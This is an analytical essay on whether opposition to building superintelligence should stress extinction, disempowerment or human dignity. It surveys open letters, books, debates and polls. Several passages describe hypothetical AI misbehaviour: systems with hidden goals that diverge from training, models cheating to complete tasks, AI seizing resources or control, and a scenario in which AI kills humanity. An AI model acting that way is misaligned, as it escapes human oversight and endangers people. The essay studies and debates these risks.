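# Should the case against building superintelligence rest on extinction, or on disempowerment and dignity?

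## From the 2023 extinction statement to the 2025 call for a ban

Superintelligence is AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, politicians, clergy and campaigners have argued that governments should stop them. These opponents agree on that demand far more than on the reason for it.

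The extinction argument is that nobody should build superintelligence because it could kill everyone. The disempowerment argument is that people would lose control over their economy, government and future, even if they survived. The dignity argument is that replacing people in work, relationships and judgement wrongs them or degrades human life, whatever the material benefits. Somebody who warns of "existential risk" may mean either extinction or lasting disempowerment, because the term covers both extinction and any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects.

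Much of the dispute has taken place in open letters, because whoever drafts one must choose wording that many others will sign.

### One sentence about extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI's reasons ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to human obsolescence and a society-wide loss of control. More than 30,000 people signed. No major company paused, and the best-known signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, as the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien recalled in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025).

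The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much narrower statement on 30 May 2023. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains nothing about jobs, freedom or dignity, and no request for a pause or a law. In a short preamble, CAIS explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. A researcher who privately fears extinction can say so more easily after seeing several hundred colleagues do it.

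Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the one-sentence CAIS statement. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three companies that were building the most advanced systems. Signing was easy for them because the statement didn't commit them to anything specific. The blogger Zvi also signed it, though he had declined to sign the pause letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he says the pause letter did lasting damage. He thinks it weakened the effect of the CAIS statement, and says opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause. He also suggests asking the people who signed the CAIS statement whether they would reaffirm it.

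### A ban with two conditions and no stated reason

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed its call for a six-month pause with the thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is wide agreement among scientists that "it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Unlike the pause, this conditional prohibition has no end date, and it does not cover ordinary AI tools.

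FLI put its reasons in a preamble, and their order is nearly the reverse of what a reader of the CAIS statement would expect. The list opens with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment". Freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control follow, then national security, and extinction comes at the very end, introduced by the word "even". The press release for the launch, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, repeats the list in the same order, so the order was probably deliberate. (FLI's website now dates that page 27 March 2026, but the release belongs to the October 2025 launch.)

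The sentence that people endorse includes none of this and gives no reason for the ban. One person can sign it out of fear that everyone will die and another out of disgust at chatbots that befriend children, and neither has to accept the other's view.

The two conditions for lifting the ban do address different objections, though. Scientific consensus on safety and control addresses extinction and the kind of disempowerment in which machines escape human control. It would do little for someone who objects to people being replaced at all, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still take over their work. Nor does it settle who would control the superintelligence, since a single company with firm control of its system might meet the condition. Only the second condition, public consent, covers these worries, because the public can withhold it for any reason.

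At launch the list had more than 700 names. FLI wanted a coalition of groups that backed one demand for different reasons. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist; Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. According to O'Brien, the organisers brought in Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's political movement while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI.

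The industry endorsed a warning about extinction more readily than a demand to stop, and the heads of major AI companies who signed in 2023 did not sign in 2025. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who was then president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but had not expected them to sign. FLI's roundup of that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, cited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories, but the only executives it named were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang.

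The count was already close to 65,000 when FLI sent that newsletter. By July 2026 it had reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. About nine tenths of the signatures therefore arrived in the first few weeks.

The personal notes that came with the signatures show that people signed the same sentence for different reasons. Russell described superintelligence as a technology that, by its developers' own account, "has a significant chance to cause human extinction". Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, wrote about "dignity and justice" and the foundations of a common humanity. Prince Harry wanted AI to serve people and not replace them. Moore called the creation of such machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", which combines an argument about risk with a moral one. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of systems that imitate humans,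 "groom our kids" and sell advertising. He took this to be what the companies mean by superintelligence, but it doesn't fit FLI's definition, and his complaint is mostly about products already on sale.

Others signed because they feared catastrophe. Zvi expects superintelligence, built under anything like present conditions, to kill probably everyone on the planet, though he also mentions the loss of control over the future. The blog post *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* is by a signatory who had held off from earlier appeals for a pause but joined this one to avoid existential risk. Writing in Asia Times, the AI researcher Mary-Anne Williams treats loss of control as the underlying problem and extinction as one of several possible results. She imagines one system that is told to end climate change and eliminates humanity, and another that is told to maximise happiness and locks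 every human brain into a loop of pleasure, leaving everyone alive. Since loss of control leads to both outcomes, it would be a mistake to treat the arguments from extinction and disempowerment as entirely separate.

### Why FLI chose this wording

Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that the organisers kept the statement minimal to attract a broad and diverse set of signatories. Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's executive director, told him that the only thing likely to stop the companies was a realisation at every level of society "that this is not actually what we want". Aguirre thought most people already believed this but were not yet "feeling free to state their beliefs out loud". FLI's own poll, released the same day, also suggested that most people held this belief. His argument repeats the common-knowledge reasoning of 2023 but applies it to a much larger public.

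Tegmark's explanation was more openly political. He told O'Brien that past arguments about AI had been "the nerds versus the nerds", but that the criticism had now gone mainstream. He sympathised with chief executives who felt unable to leave the race, so he thought it important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. A stigma works better when more kinds of people share it, which may best explain why Bannon and Rice appear on the same list. Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre told these reporters why extinction comes last in the preamble, but Aguirre's own view of the danger is closer to disempowerment. He said that after superintelligence "the machines are going to be in charge", and that "we really don't know" whether that will go well for humanity.

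Zvi reports that Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the extinction argument, would have written the 2025 statement differently but signed it to avoid quarrelling over small differences. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described its 2023 letter as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, and credited FLI's 2025 statement with combining a broad consensus with a call for action.

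The sharpest criticism came from outside and targeted the conditions for lifting the ban. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how research would continue under such a rule. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who had imagined that the authors added the clause as a concession to people like Ball.

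Ball and Tegmark then debated this on a podcast recorded by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball doubted that a legislature could define superintelligence without also banning systems that most people would want, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics. FLI's own wording supports his point about definitions, since its preamble speaks of "essentially all cognitive tasks" and its press release of "most cognitive tasks", and a statute would have to choose. Tegmark answered that the law needs no definition. Drug regulators require the maker to show independent experts that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, rather than banning drugs that cause a particular deformity, and he would ask the same of AI companies. Ball replied that this was a licensing system rather than a ban. He also predicted that a regulator with such wide powers would go beyond preventing catastrophe.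 He expected that somebody would eventually insist that a model must not put anyone out of work, and that established interests would use the rule to block useful technology.

That last objection matters to the choice of argument. Someone who cares only about extinction can share Ball's worry and ask for a narrower test, but for someone who signed because they feared economic obsolescence, a regulator that considers jobs is part of what they wanted.

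### The ban as one principle among thirty-three

FLI took this broader approach further in 2026. In January it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans for a secret meeting, and none of them knew who else was coming, according to The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and MAGA commentators. The meeting resulted in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI published on 4 March.

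It has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentrated power, "the human experience", liberty, and corporate accountability. The ban is the third principle under the first heading, between one requiring that humans be able to override AI systems and one requiring an off-switch. Later principles would protect family and faith communities, bar legal personhood for AI, require labels on machine-made content, and impose criminal penalties on some executives. Many of these address harm that AI already does and would make sense even if superintelligence never arrived.

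The wording of the ban is almost the same as in October 2025, but it now requires scientific consensus that superintelligence "can be done" safely, rather than that it "will be done" safely. Read strictly, the new version is weaker, because even if superintelligence can be built safely, a company in a hurry may still build it badly. There is no sign that anyone intended the difference.

The declaration rests its case on disempowerment and dignity alone, and the word "extinction" does not occur in it. FLI's preamble centers on a "race to replace" humans as creators, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, while power gathers in unaccountable institutions and their machines. It comes closest to extinction in a remark about a fringe that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". In the press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*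 (Hardin, 2026), Aguirre likewise spoke of harmed children, lost jobs and a handful of billionaires. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person".

The later statement drew a broader coalition. The Future of Life Institute's website lists 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations, including teachers' and actors' unions with no obvious connection to the debate about rogue AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who had signed the CAIS statement as head of Inflection AI, a start-up, also signed the later one. So did ControlAI and PauseAI, two groups that campaign on extinction, which suggests that they saw no conflict between its wider aims and their own case.

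Some of the signatures may be weak evidence of support for a ban. Only FLI signed the preamble, and the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, attached a statement that calls work "an essential element of human dignity". It adds eight policies, on subjects such as collective bargaining and copyright, but none on superintelligence. It also urges people to recognise the limits of AI, which in the institute's view does not supersede the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. The extinction argument depends on AI without such limits. A union that doubts AI's abilities could still agree with a scientist who fears them that humans should be in charge, but the two would probably disagree about how urgent a ban is.

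CAIS has since widened its appeal. It has promised to deliver the signatures gathered by Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by online video creators, to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. The signatories call for a global slowdown through international agreements because AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it". The campaign page also covers deepfakes, scams, artists who compete with copies of themselves, and children raised by algorithms, though it includes a warning that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity. CAIS has meanwhile made the 2023 text more explicit on its own site, where the page was titled *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* by November 2026.

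## What each argument claims and which policy it supports

### Extinction

The fullest version of the extinction argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The book starts with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI that behaves helpfully in training may turn out to have a goal that only coincided with helpfulness there.

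Their next premise is that a much more capable system will prevail when its goals conflict with people's. We can predict this without knowing how it would win, just as we can predict that a good chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. Most goals, pursued far enough, conflict with people's because energy and raw materials help with nearly any goal, and people are using some of them. The system could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

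If that is right, it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence first or how good their intentions are, so Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build it. They propose an international treaty under which owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 would require monitoring, with military force as a last resort against a state that defies it. They set the threshold that low because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence needs, and they think the first mistake would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it.

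Recent AI has challenged the premise about goals more than the other premises. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, recalls that ten years ago it seemed plausible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Systems now work out what people want from a short, vague request. When their goals diverge from people's, the goals are often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to complete a task. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that knowing what people want is different from wanting it too, and that a model that cheats has usually understood the task. The evidence therefore counts against wholly alien goals in today's systems, but it is less informative about a system that no one could stop from cheating.

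The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the argument more broadly, and spent the autumn of 2026 disputing it with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most doom scenarios "preposterous", including one in which a machine consumes human bodies to make paperclips. He thinks they rest on the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. In an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he likened this idea of intelligence to a "wish-granting potion". He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

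Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He added that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecasts, often without specific training, so their abilities do improve together. He also pointed out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome their failures at simple arithmetic, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. This record greatly weakens the idea that AI will stall below human level. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, because even a brilliant chemist has to wait for the reaction, but it is a reason to expect delay rather than safety.

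Pinker also asks why a superintelligent machine would want power. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his view that goals "are extraneous to the intelligence itself". The introduction to Pinker in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him attributing despots to natural selection in "a certain species of primate". Yudkowsky and Soares agree that goals and intelligence are separate, which is why they don't expect a clever machine to become kind. They expect it to take control of resources, even without a lust for domination, because resources help with almost any goal.

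Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, covers the prairies with factories and then kills humanity with biological weapons because people are in its way. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, picks out two more of his objections. Pinker dismisses Alexander's estimate of a 25–30% chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points", and he counts AI's reliance on chips and electricity that humans produce as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand control of that production to AI. If he is right, people would disempower themselves before any extinction by giving machines the factories and power stations that the machines need to survive without humans.

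Robbins adds that both men want regulation and neither wants a ban now, though Alexander thinks a permanent ban may be the only alternative if research on controlling AI falls short. Believing in extinction risk therefore doesn't determine which policy someone supports. People as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept the project under any licence, but people who put the odds at one in four can still disagree about whether to stop or slow down.

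### Would everyone die?

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that AI may take control but doubts that it would then kill everybody. Commenting on Hutchinson's post, he put the chance that the species survives past 2100 after losing power at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. He reasons that keeping humans alive would take few resources, since all of present civilisation needs about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's. Some people could therefore survive if even a tiny fraction of AIs cared slightly about keeping them around, out of nostalgia, say, or to honour a promise. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a superintelligence might keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, and reject each idea because the superintelligence could make something that suited it better. MacAskill's estimate is also only about whether the species survives, which it could do even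 if a takeover killed billions.

MacAskill's position is part of a wider shift among longtermists, people who give great weight to how present choices affect the very distant future. According to Hutchinson, a decade ago they mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone, and now they worry much more about a few people using AI to seize extreme power. She says this is because aligning AI with human goals looks more promising than it did, and because AI has advanced slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. She adds that the US government seems unusually opposed to safety legislation.

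She isn't sure the shift is justified. Extinction is permanent, whereas most attempts to shape the far future fade, although an immortal dictator's might not. She also suspects a social motive, since more people find concentrated power plausible than extinction, which gives campaigners an incentive to emphasise concentrated power. MacAskill offered some evidence of the shift from his survey at a summit in February 2026, though he notes that the sample of 16 people is tiny. Respondents ranked concentration of human power through AI first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second.

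Surveys often combine these outcomes. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who agrees with MacAskill and one who agrees with Yudkowsky could give the same answer, so the result doesn't show how likely researchers think it is that everyone dies.

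### Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting, striking and boycotting. The larger reason, the paper argues, is that these institutions can't function without human labour and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

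In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People spend their wages on things they want, which gives firms a reason to supply those things. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and with them their influence over what firms produce. Firms that keep humans in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Wages may rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so people would have little warning in the early years.

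Culture has also depended on people to hold and spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and spread ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' systems adopt the same personality. Sydney has done little harm, but it spreads because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

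Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would have little to fear from a strike, a mutiny or an uprising, even if elections continued.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but can no longer direct the economy or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They think this could also end in extinction, so a person can fear extinction without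 expecting a sudden takeover.

An obvious objection is that people would notice and use one institution to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The reply is good, but it doesn't prove that the state would abuse its position. Pensioners already live largely on state payments and keep plenty of political power, but in countries that still need workers.

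*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to a different weakness in scenarios of this kind, their assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. That assumption looks safer now than when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. It is harder to predict how quickly firms and governments would let AI replace people.

The argument also fits a ban on superintelligence poorly, which is a bigger difficulty for campaigners. Kulveit and colleagues think small, steady improvements in AI would be enough to disempower people. They propose measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may own, taxing its revenues and strengthening democracy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the work after AI development, in managing how society integrates AI and in meeting people's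 needs.

Yet Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping human disempowerment. That gives supporters of a ban on superintelligence their best chance to make their case. People lose their leverage when machines outcompete them in almost every role, and a machine that could do so would by definition be close to superintelligence. A ban would therefore keep people necessary for some things, though weaker AI would still erode their influence.

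In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of FLI argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it" to whoever builds them. Even if such a system tried to obey, it would think so much faster and more deeply than its overseers that they could not follow what they were approving. They could ask other AI systems to check its work, but then they would have to trust those systems. If Aguirre is right, a company or country that races to build superintelligence in order to control it would not gain the control it expects. His argument doesn't depend on anyone dying, and it concerns superintelligence specifically, so it supports a ban better than the gradual disempowerment argument does.

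### Giving up control on purpose

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer, they argue, it makes sense for people to drive far less. By the same reasoning, if an AI prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

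Mills also quoted past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency. Elon Musk has repeated his prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors".

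Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to surrender human free will, and wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

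The case for a handover is probably the hardest challenge to the disempowerment argument, because losing control may not be bad at all if the machine decides better. Amodei's appeal to legitimacy is a good answer, since people can object to an efficient autocrat for the same reason. But his distinction between governing and completing tasks is less secure. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who let machines complete nearly every task will also lose control of government, even if no law ever gives a machine authority. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Voters would then be unable to supervise them.

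If a campaign asks only for "human control", its opponents will agree. Wang and Altman defend human control while leading their companies' efforts to build more powerful AI, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using such phrases without substantially changing their products.

### Dignity

Many religious and conservative critics would object even to a machine that behaved perfectly. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, told Axios that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents". Michael Toscano, on the American right, charges that Silicon Valley wants to "supplant the human person". *Antiqua et Nova*, a note the Vatican published in January 2025 under Pope Francis, describes AI as "a tool to complement human intelligence rather than replace its richness". That May, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity,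 justice and labour".

The common premise is that work, care and judgement are part of a good life as well as a way to get things done. Superintelligence would be able to replace people in all three. Building it would therefore wrong people, or degrade their lives, even if it also made them rich.

But the premise may support only limits on how people use AI. The evangelical leader Walter Kim, whom Hardin quotes, warned against a race to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which suggests that some parameters would be enough. The Vatican note calls for responsible use but not for a ban on superintelligence. Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser who signed FLI's call for a ban, is best known for "algorethics", his word for building ethical limits into algorithms. Johnnie Moore, also an evangelical, goes further and calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because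 ordinary AI tools can help cure diseases. But he also argues from risk, adding that nobody knows how to control superintelligent machines.

Sharing the gains would only partly answer the complaint, because a guaranteed income replaces a wage but doesn't make anyone needed. Limits on use look more promising. A law could reserve judging, teaching or the care of the dying for people, and many who care about dignity would be satisfied with that. But such laws would have to survive competition from firms and countries that ignore them, and Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that they would. The dignity argument therefore supports a ban only if a campaigner also argues that these laws would fail under competition, or that building superintelligence is wrong in itself. Otherwise it supports rules about companions, classrooms and courts.

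### Three kinds of superintelligence

Three hypothetical cases show the differences. In the first, a company builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. In the second, the superintelligence obeys one company or state perfectly. In the third, it is safe and does all the work, and everyone shares its benefits. FLI would keep its ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support.

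| Superintelligence | Extinction argument | Disempowerment argument | Dignity argument | FLI condition that would block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls it | Applies | Applies | Applies | Scientific consensus |
| One company or state controls it | Applies only if the owner uses it to kill | Applies | Applies where the owner replaces people | Public support |
| Safe and shared, but does all the work | Does not apply | Applies in part | Applies | Public support, if people withhold it |

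Yudkowsky, Soares and Aguirre all have the uncontrolled machine in mind, and Aguirre doubts that the other two machines are possible. On their view, the scientific condition would block every superintelligence that anyone could build in the near future, so the choice of argument would make little difference to the policy.

Someone who thinks control is achievable has more reason to worry about the concentration of power, as many longtermists now do, because only the public could then stop a company with a perfectly obedient machine. Public support is a fragile safeguard because the owner of a superintelligence could become very good at producing it.

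Opponents of superintelligence would disagree about one that was safe and whose benefits were shared. A person whose only objection was extinction would have no reason left to oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues would still see relative disempowerment, since people would have comfortable lives and votes but nobody would need their labour. A majority might well accept this arrangement, and FLI's ban would then end. Johnnie Moore, who considers creating such machines immoral, would presumably still object, but both conditions for lifting the ban could be met without his agreement.

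FLI's statement calls for public support before the ban ends but doesn't provide a way for people to withdraw that support later. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where political power comes from, people who changed their minds after a few years of living with superintelligence might no longer have the leverage to stop it.

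## Which argument moves the public

Campaigners often defend their choice of argument by saying that it works. That can mean it makes people believe in a risk, raises the risk's salience (how high it ranks among their concerns), or makes them willing to act, for example by signing a petition. The extinction argument has done better at making people believe in the risk than at the other two.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher, so fewer than one in ten of those who thought it likely treated AI as a leading political issue. Perhaps many of them chose "likely" without much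 thought, or believed that voting wouldn't help.

Belief can rise quickly when people hear the argument at length. In March 2026 Harvard hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it.

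These people had chosen to attend, and 93% of them already thought the risk should be a global priority. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two persuaded anyone. Respondents reported their beliefs and priorities, but not whether they planned to join a campaign.

### Two tests of what makes people act

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people to find out which messages would get Americans to act. The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025, ending the day before FLI published its call for a ban. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI.

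The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the best and the worst as reasons to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Researchers use this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly.

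In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people choose it as best minus the number of times they choose it as worst. The example below uses invented figures for 100 people who all see the same four messages.

| Invented message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 15 | +30 |
| Extinction | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| A divisive message | 30 | 30 | 0 |
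| A dull message | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The scores add up to zero, so unless all four messages tie, at least one must score below zero, even if all of them would get people to sign something. The 20 people who chose extinction as the best reason might join a campaign about it whatever its overall score. A score of zero can mean either that a message divides people or that hardly anybody notices it.

In the real survey, the jobs theme had the highest average, and children also did very well with each of its three messages. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to choose inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk finished last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

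Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the theme's average considerably. Mental health would have averaged about zero without a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style, and existential risk did badly across so many groups that poor drafting probably does not fully explain the result.

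Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why the extinction argument failed: people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence that any of this applies to AI, and their results count against the first reason. The themes of weapons of mass destruction and children's safety both did better than extinction, even though they also remind people of death. On children's safety, people in focus groups kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots.

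Unfamiliarity is a better explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could change opinion when warnings about AI have not. The film's audience knew about Hiroshima, and many people still remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the extinction argument may become more persuasive once people have seen AI systems get out of control on a smaller scale.

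The survey is less useful for comparing extinction with disempowerment, freedom or dignity, because none of those three was among its themes. Inequality is perhaps the closest to disempowerment, and it did poorly. Jobs overlap with dignity. In Seismic's focus groups, people who worried about work often talked about respect and how easily a machine could replace them, even though American unemployment was only 4.2%. This hints that dignity might do well, but someone would have to test it. The focus groups also gave a reason for caution about jobs, since people rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

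The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action more directly. In a funding proposal on Manifund, its director described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The lab planned to show different harms to different parts of a sample, so that nobody had to choose between them, and then see whether people would sign a petition or join a group.

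The lab ran its randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These figures are second-hand, from a technology founder's summary in the LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index rates each harm relative to the most effective one, so it would be wrong to read extinction's score as 14% of people being willing to act.

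By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is a high rate, but the post doesn't break down the signatures by which harm participants read about, so it doesn't show whether reading about the environment produced more signatures than reading about extinction. The post reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People also responded more to harm happening now and to harm to others they cared about.

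A data centre that drives up a town's water bills fits this description well. Gradual disempowerment doesn't, because it has no obvious culprit or date. A story about a few executives taking decisions away from everyone else might fit better, because it gives people someone to be angry with.

The post finds the same pattern in how people behave. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and residents could expect to influence a local planning decision, whereas no single council or government can deliver what PauseAI was asking for.

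Even so, extinction came last in two countries under two different methods, which is fairly good evidence that, before the autumn of 2026, it was a poor way to get the general public to act. The results are less consistent on what to say instead. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in Britain, and Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test the environment.

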